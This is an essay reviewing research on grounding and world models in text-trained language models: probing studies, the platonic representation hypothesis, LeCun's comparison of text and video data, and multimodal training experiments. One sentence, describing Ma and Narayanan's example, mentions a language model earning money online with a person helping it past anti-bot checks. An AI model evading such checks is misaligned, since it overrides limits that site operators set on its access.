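Even if all these replies fail and a text-only system's words mean nothing to it, a further argument is needed to show that the system cannot be generally intelligent. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) is unusual in defending this step openly. Bakshi counts grounding among 23 constraints on any general intelligence, and includes a constraint only if a system without it would be unable to master some substantial class of tasks. But most of Bakshi's reasons for including grounding don't concern the ability to master tasks. One is that human concepts grow out of bodily experience, which is a fact about humans rather than about general intelligence. Another is that an agent whose symbols are not connected to the shared world could not be a witness or sign a contract, but a court may refuse to hear a witness without doubting that the witness can solve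 the case.

Harnad now distinguishes the ability to use language from the feeling of understanding it. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, he insists that the model has no such feeling and does not understand what it writes, but he is surprised by how much it can do with language. If the missing part is a feeling, its absence is no reason to expect mistakes in a proof or a program. Harnad also thinks the model lacks the sensory and motor skills of a robot. That limits what it can do, but does not obviously limit its cognitive work.

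Bender and Koller come close to giving up the fourth premise in their own paper. They say that if translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages became as accurate as systems trained on translated sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They respond that accurate translation may not require understanding. One could say the same about legal research, chemistry or any other task that a model does well. Each use of this response preserves the claim about understanding but makes it less useful for predicting what models can do.

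Grounding and ability also come apart in the other direction. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an agent in a simulated room that learned the name of an unfamiliar object from a single encounter and could then pick the object up on request. They have little doubt that its words refer to the things in its small world. But the agent could do almost nothing else, while GPT-4, whose grounding was in dispute, could pass law exams. Chalmers notes that the version of GPT-4 trained with images did about as well on such exams as the version without them, which suggests that pictures added little to that kind of work. (The leading models of 2026 have all learned from images, so their successes are not a clean test of text alone.)

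Some tasks require information about particular objects. A text-only system cannot tell which of two objects on a table is the coconut, however much it has read about coconuts, and neither can a botanist on the telephone. The botanist lacks input at that moment, which a camera or a person at the other end could provide. To show that text-only training limits intelligence, a critic would need a task that the system still failed after someone had supplied the missing information in words.

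In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that intelligence requires grounding, by which they mean a consistent tie between symbols and something outside the symbols. They define intelligence as having motivation, predicting what will happen, understanding cause and effect, and learning from experience. They think prediction needs no grounding, and cite language models that pass the Turing test as proof. They argue that the other three need it, because a system that only predicts symbols has no reason to prefer one outcome to another and cannot see what its own actions change. Human ratings of a model's answers, software tools that return results, and a digital environment with stable rules can all provide grounding, so a system does not need a place in physical space. Their example is a language model that earns money online by fixing code and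 selling small programs, with a person to help it past checks meant to keep out bots.

The requirement follows largely from the definition, since a system must have experience to learn from it. Any language model that has gone through reinforcement learning and can run code meets the requirement, because it has the kinds of feedback that Ma and Narayanan describe. Their thesis therefore rules out a model that has only been pretrained, but not the text route. They leave open whether text alone could ground meaning, and say that their argument works either way. They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, which they expect to be the easier route because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build.

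A more modest version of the grounding argument is also about how easily meaning can be learned. The forum essay *LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave* describes sitting at a Korean temple festival with a leaflet, able to sound out some of the letters but not to understand any of the words. The essay takes this as a sign of how hard a language model's task is, and suggests that a picture of an elephant teaches more easily than a long description. It does not call learning from text alone impossible, but says that it may take an absurd amount of computing power to recover what other kinds of data would provide with far less. If so, lacking senses makes learning harder, and how much harder depends on how much of the world people have already written down.

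## What models trained on text know about the physical world

A model trained on text may have learned about the world the text describes, or only which words tend to follow others. Good answers don't show which it learned, because either kind of learning could produce them. Researchers therefore look inside the network for a representation of what the text describes, such as a map, a timeline or the positions of pieces on a board.

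### Probes, edits and a board game

A network's activations are the vectors it computes while processing an input. To find out whether they contain some fact, a researcher runs many examples through the network, records the activations and, without changing the network, trains a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the fact from them. A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector plus a constant, *ŷ = w·x + b*. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the information is present in the activations.

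A network may not use the information a probe finds in its activations. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations until the probe gives a different reading, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes to match.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did both with a small transformer called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. The network received only lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. Its input did not include the rules or any description of the board. A disc may change color several times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show which squares are black.

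After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. It had not simply memorized the games. Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02 percent.

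Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the same probes on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe got 1.7 percent wrong at the seventh of the eight layers, against about 26 percent on an untrained network. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe might have computed the board from the moves by itself.

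To make the edit, they chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps, *x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x*, where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they wanted. They repeated this in several successive layers, because later layers also draw on unedited information from earlier moves. In 1,000 test positions, the network's original predictions differed from the legal moves on the edited board by 2.68 moves on average, and its predictions after the edit differed by 0.12. The edit worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, which is hard to explain unless the network was computing its moves from an internal board.

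The board state later proved easier to read from the model than Li and colleagues had thought. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a linear probe works well if it is trained to identify the disc on a square as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than by its color. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found the board layout in all of them.

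Othello-GPT shows that predicting the next token can produce a model of whatever generated the tokens. But Othello is an easy case, because the moves completely determine the board and the random games contained no mistakes or lies. Ordinary text omits most of the scene it describes, and some of the details it includes are wrong.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Meta's Llama-2 language models represent where places are. These models had learned from text alone, so they are a cleaner test of what text can teach than the leading models of 2026. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places through each model and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They also trained probes to predict the years in which historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the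 dates of news headlines.

They scored the probes with *R²* = 1 − (squared error of the predictions)/(squared error of always guessing the average), so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Probes of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for years of death and 0.75 for headlines, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. People write much more about which country a city is in than about which side of a borough a school is on.

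A probe could score well even if the model had no map and its activations recorded only which country a place is in, because the probe could learn where each country is and put every place at its center. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. The 70-billion-parameter model's average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position, which Gurnee and Tegmark considered weak evidence for a map. They also found single neurons that tracked location or date. When they fixed one of the date neurons at different values, the model changed the decade it gave for a song, a film and a book.

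Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probing with static word vectors, a much older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, calculated from the words that appear near it. To represent a place, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in its name. Even so, a linear probe reached an *R²* of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places and people that share a name, matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on year of death. Most of Llama-2's advantage over the averaged word vectors came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, and every method was poor at ordering places within a country or people within a century.

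Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding can't distinguish a model of the world from associations between words. That is a fair objection to calling Llama-2's activations a map, but the result is still encouraging evidence of what text can teach. If crude statistics about neighboring words recover about half of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, a learner can get a rough idea of geography from text alone. Barenholtz's argument does cast doubt on whether the model has anything precise enough to plan a route with.

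### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested route planning by training transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination, and then the compass directions between them. The transformers never received a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97 percent of new trips.

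Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated two routes alike when they ended at the same intersection and had the same destination, since exactly the same continuations are possible for both. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1. A network trained on random wandering scored 0.50, but when they drew the map that its directions implied, some streets pointed in impossible directions and others needed flyovers.

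The problem appeared when the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With a 1 percent chance of replacement at each step, the share of valid trips by the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 66 percent, and with a 10 percent chance it fell to 6 percent. Actual language models had a related weakness in seating logic puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but scored only 0.21 on recognizing when two different sets of clues left the same possibilities open.

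The taxi result is still a popular argument against language models. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, an August article on world models, 蒋 (2026) attributes the failure with detours to the lack of a human-like mental map. A month later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the same networks and found that this explanation was wrong for one of them.

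The network trained on random wandering did contain a good map. Beckmann and colleagues could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. They then replaced the internal code for the taxi's location with the code for another intersection, one move from the destination. The network chose the correct turn for the new location in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 8 percent when they inserted the code for a random intersection.

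Beckmann and colleagues traced these errors to the network losing track of the taxi's current intersection. The network represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in one vector space. The signal for the current intersection weakens when the taxi has already made many turns but is still far from its destination, which was very rare in the training data. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network gives a turn that would be legal there. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the success rate with a 75 percent chance of detours rose from 63 to 72 percent, so the map was usable, but more than a quarter of trips still failed.

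The table combines the size of each training set, from the taxi study, with measurements by Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Intersections the method could identify reliably | Streets recovered by a probe | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 31 million | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
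| Random wandering | 91 million | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The original conclusion still holds for the networks trained on efficient routes. The network trained on random wandering also had the most data, but ten times as many efficient routes had made almost no difference, so the variety of the routes probably mattered more than the amount of data. A driver who always takes the best route leaves no record of what happens after a wrong turn. It isn't obvious whether ordinary text is more like the efficient routes or the random ones, because textbooks mostly present the right answer, while repair forums and bug reports describe many mistakes and what people did next.

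### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Knowing a city's layout is different from knowing why things move. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between two bodies, *F = Gm₁m₂/r²*, where *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

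Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that learns to predict planets' positions also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, with each planet's position written as tokens. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an *R²* above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet. A network that already represented masses and distances should have learned this easily, but the transformer predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that described its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), which does not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities.

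In the same study, Vafa and colleagues also tested networks that had learned Othello. They trained the networks to write out the full board and found that a wrong board often still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks had kept the distinctions that affected the next token and blurred many of the others. Similarly, the taxi network had similar internal representations for intersections with the same legal turns. Next-token training therefore rewards a network for modeling the world only as far as the world affects the text. An article about why a bridge collapsed depends on much more of the world than a list of moves does, though never on all of it.

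In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue that the failure with orbits was partly due to how Vafa and colleagues set up the task. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network starts training with no information about which bins are close together, so it had to learn that bin 3,501 is next to bin 3,502. Even after 20 billion tokens it had learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not work out a force that depends on the distance *r*.

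Liu and colleagues used plain numbers in place of the bins and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get from there to Newton, they limited it to the most recent positions. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

*r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²*,

where *a* is the acceleration that gravity causes. With a long history, a network can continue the curve without ever computing *a*. With only two positions there is no curve to fit, and the network's activations came to represent the force. So the transformer design does not prevent a network from learning a physical law. But Liu and colleagues already knew the law when they chose the restriction, and a scientist facing an unknown law would not know which restriction to choose.

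None of these networks was trained on English text. Language models are trained on thousands of textbooks that state, derive and apply Newton's law of gravity, so they don't need to rediscover it from a table of positions. They could still fail to apply it to a situation described without mentioning gravity, just as students do.

### What words leave out about the senses

Physics is unusually well documented, but few people write down how hard to squeeze a ripe peach. In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. Some ratings covered qualities such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a thing is, and others covered how strongly people experience it through each sense or through actions of the hands, feet or mouth. The models agreed most with people on ratings that had little to do with the body, less on the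 senses, and least on movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features.

We would expect that pattern if text carried less information about bodily experience than about emotion or social life. It is weaker evidence about ability, because a person who has never been able to smell might rate "garlic" unusually and still be a good chemist. Models trained with images also often differ from earlier text-only models in size and later training, so experiments that add or remove only the images are a better test of what the images contribute.

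### Whether text and image models converge

If text leaves something out, more text might make up for much of it. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that because different kinds of data all come from the same world, models trained on them represent it in increasingly similar ways as the models grow. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's image of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects, with words and pictures as the shadows. If the models converged completely, a large enough text model would represent the world much as a vision model does, and adding pictures would change little.

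To measure the resemblance, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, a vision model identifies the ten most similar pictures. For its caption, a language model identifies the ten most similar captions. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

*score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Tᵢ ∩ Vᵢ| / 10*,

where *n* is the number of pairs, *Tᵢ* is the text model's list for pair *i* and *Vᵢ* is the vision model's. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that larger and better language models generally scored higher.

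The scores are still low. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) measured 0.154 for the language model Qwen2.5-72B against the vision model DINOv2. This means the two models agreed on about 15% of neighbors, which is well above chance but far from sharing a representation of the world. Some of the gap may never close, because a caption describes only part of a photograph. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that their theoretical argument fails when an observation loses information in this way.

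In October 2026, Dominik Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision model to a text model without any captioned pictures, using only the pattern of distances within a set of images and within a separate set of captions. Researchers had previously matched the vocabularies of two languages in much the same way. When Balestriero and LeCun repeated the test with the language model Qwen3-8B, the matching assigned 83 percent of photographs to the correct category out of ten. With 100 categories, the correct one was among the top five guesses 48 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. The captions were plain descriptions of photographs, which makes the matching easier than it would be with ordinary prose. Still, it could work only if the two models arranged the things in the pictures in broadly similar ways.

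### A small model against one 660 times larger

Balestriero and LeCun posted their paper on October 29. Cadot (2026) wrote in the French outlet Numerama, in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…*, that they claim a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Cadot also quoted an AI influencer who said LeCun had been right.

Balestriero and LeCun measured the overlap between lists of neighbors. Their small model, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184 against the vision model DINOv2, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.151 for Llama-3-70B. So their model shared about 1.8 neighbors in ten with DINOv2, while the much larger language models shared about 1.5.

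The small model also learned from text, but with a different objective. Its data came from 940 million web images, each with three pieces of text: the description on the web page and two captions written by software. Training pushed the model to give similar vectors to texts about the same image, while keeping the vectors as a whole spread out so that they did not all become identical. This is a simple form of the joint-embedding approach that LeCun favors. Next-token prediction instead trains a network to continue a document. The beginning of a document and its continuation share an author and a style as well as a subject, so the network also learns a lot about wording, whereas two separate descriptions of a beach are more likely to have only the beach in common.

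Balestriero and LeCun support this with a theorem. If two models learn from different kinds of data but treat the same pairs of situations as related, then under certain conditions their vectors will be identical except for a rotation. One condition is that every observation fully determines the situation it came from, and captions don't meet it.

Balestriero and LeCun also trained a network of the same size on the same texts to predict the next token. This network is the fairest comparison, and it scored only 0.111. The joint-embedding model reached about that level after 21.6 million training samples instead of 900 million. This is good evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to make a text model resemble a vision model.

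The comparison with the giant models is less reliable. Software that could see the pictures wrote two of the three texts for each image, so the small model's training included visual information even though the model never processed a pixel. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun replaced those captions with text-only paraphrases of the web description, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The result also varied between training runs. A fourth run, with a different setting, scored 0.121, below both giant models, although the average over the four runs, 0.168, was still above both. The language models in this comparison also date from 2024 or earlier.

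Even a secure lead would be weak evidence about general intelligence. The small model turns a text into a vector. It cannot answer a question, write a program or explain what will happen to a glass knocked off a table. To caption pictures, Balestriero and LeCun had to attach a second network to generate the text, and in their best version that network was a fine-tuned language model. Qwen2.5-72B resembles DINOv2 less than the small model does, yet it can do many tasks that neither of them can. The small model's training objective also treats an author's choice of words as noise, which helps in matching photographs but would be a serious handicap in reading a contract. The paper could still matter for AGI if developers found a way to combine the two objectives that made a language model better at reasoning, but Balestriero and LeCun did not test this.

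### Spatial reasoning in current models

A network's activations are only indirect evidence of what it can do with a physical problem. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in the article by 蒋 that language models often make many mistakes with space or physical scenes, for instance when a user asks about an uploaded map. The article gives no error rates, and its only experimental example is the taxi study, whose networks were far smaller than today's and were not trained on any sentences. There is also contrary evidence, such as the simulated pedal bin that Google's Argon built for practice, but one successful demonstration does not show how often such a model fails.

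Test scores for the leading models would also reveal little about what text alone can teach, because a high score on a spatial test could be due to the images in their training. A low score would be a problem for both sides of the debate, because the model would have failed despite being trained on images. It would be more informative to give a model the same problem twice, once as a picture and once as a complete description in words. A model that fails only with the picture has trouble with vision, while one that also fails with the description has trouble reasoning about space, which better vision would not fix.

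## How much can be learned from text and from video

Text leaves out much about the physical world, and video might supply some of it. LeCun thinks AI will need video, because a small child takes in so much through the eyes. In July 2026 he told the RAISE Summit in Paris that "a four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs," according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). In another version of the argument, quoted in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he concluded that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text."

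### The byte comparison

LeCun (2025) gave every factor in the comparison on a lecture slide. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, and each token takes up 3 bytes:

*3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.*

A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibers between them, and each fiber carries about one byte a second:

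*16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.*

So the child is slightly ahead. The slide adds that a person would need 450,000 years to read the text at 250 words a minute, 12 hours a day. (That figure fits a reading day of eight hours; at 12 hours it would be about 300,000 years.)

Eighteen months earlier, LeCun (2024) had shown a version in which the child was much further ahead.

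| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 0.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Bytes per second in each nerve fiber | 10 | 1 |
| Total from the eyes | 11.5 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Eyes compared with text | 58 times as much | 1.3 times as much |

Most of the child's lead disappeared because LeCun lowered his estimate of how much data each optic nerve fiber carries by a factor of ten. The lower estimate is probably more accurate. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas and extrapolated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. LeCun's newer estimate works out to 8 million bits a second per eye.

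Children born blind are a problem for the argument in either version. LeCun says they get the data through touch. But Giulia Corniani and Hannes Saal estimated in 2020 that only about 230,000 nerve fibers carry touch from the whole skin. At one byte a second each, they would deliver 1.3 × 10¹³ bytes in four years, about a ninth of what the eyes deliver and a seventh of what the language model reads. Hearing adds less than touch. Blind children still grow up to do the same kinds of cognitive work as sighted ones, so a person evidently doesn't need 10¹⁴ bytes of sensory data to become generally intelligent.

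### Bytes and information

Data can take up many bytes and contain little new information. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, nearly all of it repetition. Ordinary video compression stores an occasional full frame and then mostly records what has changed, which can shrink a film to less than a hundredth of its raw size with little visible loss. The retina also removes some repetition before the signal reaches the optic nerve, so the 10¹⁴ bytes are already partly compressed, but the retina can't remove the repetition between one hour at home and the next.

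*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records LeCun's answer to this, which is that video is more redundant than text, but self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict one part of the data from another as language models do, needs redundancy. He is right that a learner needs some redundancy. A string of random digits contains as much information as its length allows, but it has no pattern to learn. A thousand clips of falling cups are redundant because the cups all fall according to the same law, and a model can learn that law from the clips. However, redundancy is useful only until the model has learned the pattern, so the thousandth hour of video of the same living room adds more bytes but teaches the model very little.

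One could instead count only the information that a person demonstrably uses. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behavior runs at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, makes about 10 keystrokes a second, and each letter of English carries only about one bit, because readers can usually guess much of what comes next. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in other skilled activities. The senses take in vastly more than that. At 10 bits a second, the child's total becomes

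*16,000 × 3,600 × 10 bits = 5.76 × 10⁸ bits = 72 megabytes.*

The total from the eyes is 1.6 million times as large as the child's 72 megabytes. To compare those 72 megabytes fairly with text, we have to compress the text too. A good language model's average penalty on ordinary text, by the −log *p* formula used in training, is around 2 per token, or about 2.9 bits. Thirty trillion tokens then contain about 11 terabytes of information, 150,000 times as much as the child's 72 megabytes.

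So the child has either slightly more data than the language model or 150,000 times less, depending on what one counts. The low figure surely understates learning, since it measures what people do, and the brain may learn a lot from sights that never affect a decision. Nobody knows what the right number between the two is. The comparison shows that children learn from very different data than language models do, and perhaps from much less of it. It gives no reason to think that a machine would learn more from a byte of video than from a byte of text.

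### Why language models came first

Developers have had both text and video data for years, but they have had much better results with text. LeCun did not expect this. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he recalls working on video prediction for at least ten years before simple prediction turned out to work so well for text. He had concentrated on video because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything."

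The robotics researcher Sergey Levine offered an explanation in a June 2025 essay, *Language Models in Plato's Cave*. He thinks language models may get their humanlike abilities by copying some of the thinking behind human writing. People observed the world, reasoned about it and wrote down the results, and a model picks up some of that reasoning as it learns to reproduce the text. Levine compares the process to an extremely indirect brain scan. The essay contrasts this account with the idea that the mind acquires its abilities through something like next-token prediction. That idea is appealing because next-token prediction is simple and produces abilities like the mind's, and scientists trust Hooke's law for springs on similar grounds, because it is simple and predicts well.

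Suppose someone writes on a repair forum that their boiler's pilot light keeps going out, and a heating engineer replies that the thermocouple has probably failed. To predict the word "thermocouple", a model has to make the diagnosis, or something close to it. A video of the same boiler shows a metal box but none of the engineer's reasoning, and the best prediction of the next frame is the same box. Similarly, the blogger segyges argues in *some thoughts on the platonic representation* that text contains little that is useless because people create it to communicate, whereas a camera records whatever is in front of it.

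Text and video differ in degree. Video of a carpenter at work also records human skill, some of which would be very hard to write down. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that video generation is underused, having mostly served entertainment so far, even though video captures important physical information that is hard to express in language. But video of the carpenter's hands doesn't show the reasons for choosing one joint over another unless the carpenter explains them aloud.

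LeCun attributes the same history to the difficulty of the prediction. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only a few hundred thousand of them. A small color picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits to store, so there are 2 to the power of 1.2 million possible pictures, and no network can assign a useful probability to each. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives his example of a camera panning across a room. The earlier frames don't determine what will come into view, so a model that has to guess every pixel produces a blurry average.

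Both explanations may be correct, but they lead to different expectations. If the difficulty is mainly in predicting pixels, a video model with a better training objective could catch up. If Levine is right, that model might predict very well how things move and still lack most of what people have worked out about law, chemistry or boilers, because that knowledge is not visible.

Levine sees the copying as a limit as well as a strength. He argues that language models acquired some of people's mental representations without having to find the learning algorithm that produced them. A system that only copied would have trouble wherever people have not yet done the thinking. This is an interpretation, and Levine reports no experiment that tests it. People also get most of their knowledge by copying. Hardly anyone who uses calculus could have invented it, yet mathematicians use it to prove new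 theorems. Whether a language model can also go beyond what it copied depends on what further training adds. Reinforcement learning, for example, rewards answers that nobody wrote.

### One network trained on text, images and video

If video contains useful knowledge that text lacks, adding video to a model's training should make the model better at something. This is hard to test on finished products because companies change many things at once. For *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a team from Meta and New York University that included LeCun trained networks from scratch and varied one factor at a time.

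Their standard network used about 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token. It learned text by predicting the next token, and images and video frames by diffusion, which means removing noise that the researchers had added. The data included web text, captioned images, video at one frame a second, and recordings from moving robots, labeled with their movements.

In the main comparison, one network trained on 520 billion tokens of text, while others trained on the same amount of text plus another 520 billion tokens that included visual data. The researchers measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average penalty per token, so lower is better. On held-out web text, the network that also learned from plain video did slightly better than the text-only one, and the network that also learned from captioned images did worst. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions,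 whose wording differs from ordinary web text, caused more of the harm than the pictures did. On a second, less familiar collection of text, all the networks trained on visual data did somewhat worse than the text-only one.

Doubling the training data with video therefore left the network's command of language almost unchanged. This suggests that adding video to a language model does little harm, but it is evidence against the idea that video would make the model much better at predicting what people write. Adding text while keeping the amount of visual data fixed did help the network produce better images from written requests. Some of that improvement must come from understanding the requests better.

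Video helped most with tasks that involve seeing and moving. In one test, the network predicted a moving robot's next view from four frames and a movement written as text. Training on 50 billion tokens of robot recordings and 50 billion of ordinary video worked better than training on 100 billion tokens of robot recordings alone. In another series with a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, raising the share of robot recordings above 1 percent brought no noticeable improvement. Other video can therefore replace most of the robot data, which is scarce.

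The most important result for developers concerns scale. For a given amount of computing, *C*, one can train a large network on a little data or a small network on a lot. Tong and colleagues trained networks of many sizes to find the best number of parameters, *N*, and the best number of training tokens, *D*:

- for language, *N* ∝ *C*^0.47 and *D* ∝ *C*^0.53
- for vision, *N* ∝ *C*^0.37 and *D* ∝ *C*^0.63

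With ten times the computing, the best language model is about 3 times as large and learns from 3.4 times as much data, while the best vision model is 2.3 times as large and learns from 4.3 times as much. The ratio of ideal visual data to ideal language data is 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at one billion, and 51 times higher at a trillion. A single network can't be ideal for both language and vision, so a developer must either give it too little visual data or use extra computing on text.

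A design called mixture of experts reduces this conflict. The network contains many small sub-networks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can store a lot without using all of it at every step. With this design, the data exponents were 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision, half as far apart. The network also learned to use more of its experts for text than for pictures, although nobody had set this split in advance. Language seems to need more room for stored knowledge, and vision needs more examples.

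These exponents are relevant to LeCun's byte count because they imply that models need much more visual data as they grow. They do not measure how much intelligence each kind of data produces. The language exponent describes the best way to lower the penalty on text, and the vision exponent describes the best way to remove noise from captioned still images. A network that predicted something more abstract than pixels or noise might have a different exponent.

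The visual side of the networks also did not really start from scratch. By default, they received pictures through SigLIP 2, an existing vision encoder that had already learned from images with captions, and so from language. The researchers left it unchanged. When the researchers used raw pixels instead, text perplexity was slightly better than with any encoder, but the networks produced worse images. The scaling runs were also small, using at most 10²¹ arithmetic operations per model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵.

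### The same training with the pictures blanked out

Adding pictures to a training set usually adds captions too, so an improvement could come from either. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *More Than Seeing* by training pairs of networks on the same 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of web documents with images. The networks in each pair had the same design and settings, and received the same words in the same order. One also received the pictures. For the other, they replaced every patch of every picture with the same fixed vector, so the network received the accompanying text but no information about what the pictures showed.

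The researchers did this at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, meaning those the network uses for any one token. They compared the penalties on ordinary text as

*gap = (penalty with blanks − penalty with pictures) / penalty with pictures*,

so a positive gap means that pictures helped. The gap ranged from −0.095 to +0.128 percent and averaged −0.006 percent. Pictures made practically no difference to how well the networks predicted text. Average scores on 15 general language tests, which covered knowledge, mathematics, logic, common sense and programming, were also closely matched. The largest network did somewhat better with pictures in programming and common sense, but not on the average of all the tests.

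Pictures helped the networks predict the words that came with them. This advantage rose from about 3.4 percent at the smallest computing budget to 8.1 percent at the largest. It grew roughly as *C*^0.26, where *C* is the amount of computing, so ten times the computing made it about 1.8 times as large.

The more surprising result came from 15 tests of spatial reasoning, given to the networks entirely in words. The tasks included following a route, locating an object from a description, and stacking blocks.

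| Text-only spatial tests | Trained with pictures | Trained with blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest network, average of six kinds of task | 15.41% | 15.10% |
| Largest network, average of six kinds of task | 44.25% | 39.87% |
| Largest network, block-stacking plans | 27.6% | 21.0% |
| Largest network, plans with 5 to 12 blocks | 16.62% | 12.99% |

The largest network scored 4.4 percentage points higher on the block-stacking test when it had been trained with pictures. To pass, a network has to write a full list of moves that reaches the right final arrangement without a single illegal move. The network trained with pictures wrote fewer plans that were legal but fell short of the goal. However, it attempted more illegal moves, often by trying to pick up a block that had another one on top. Training with pictures seems to have made it better at representing the goal arrangement but worse at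 following the rules for moving blocks.

This is the best evidence so far that training on pictures can improve reasoning in words. Because the two networks differ only in the pictures they received, the comparison answers a version of the question that studies of finished models leave open. It also shows how much networks can learn from text without pictures. Among the networks whose pictures were blanked, the average score rose by almost 25 points from the smallest to the largest, nearly six times the difference that pictures made.

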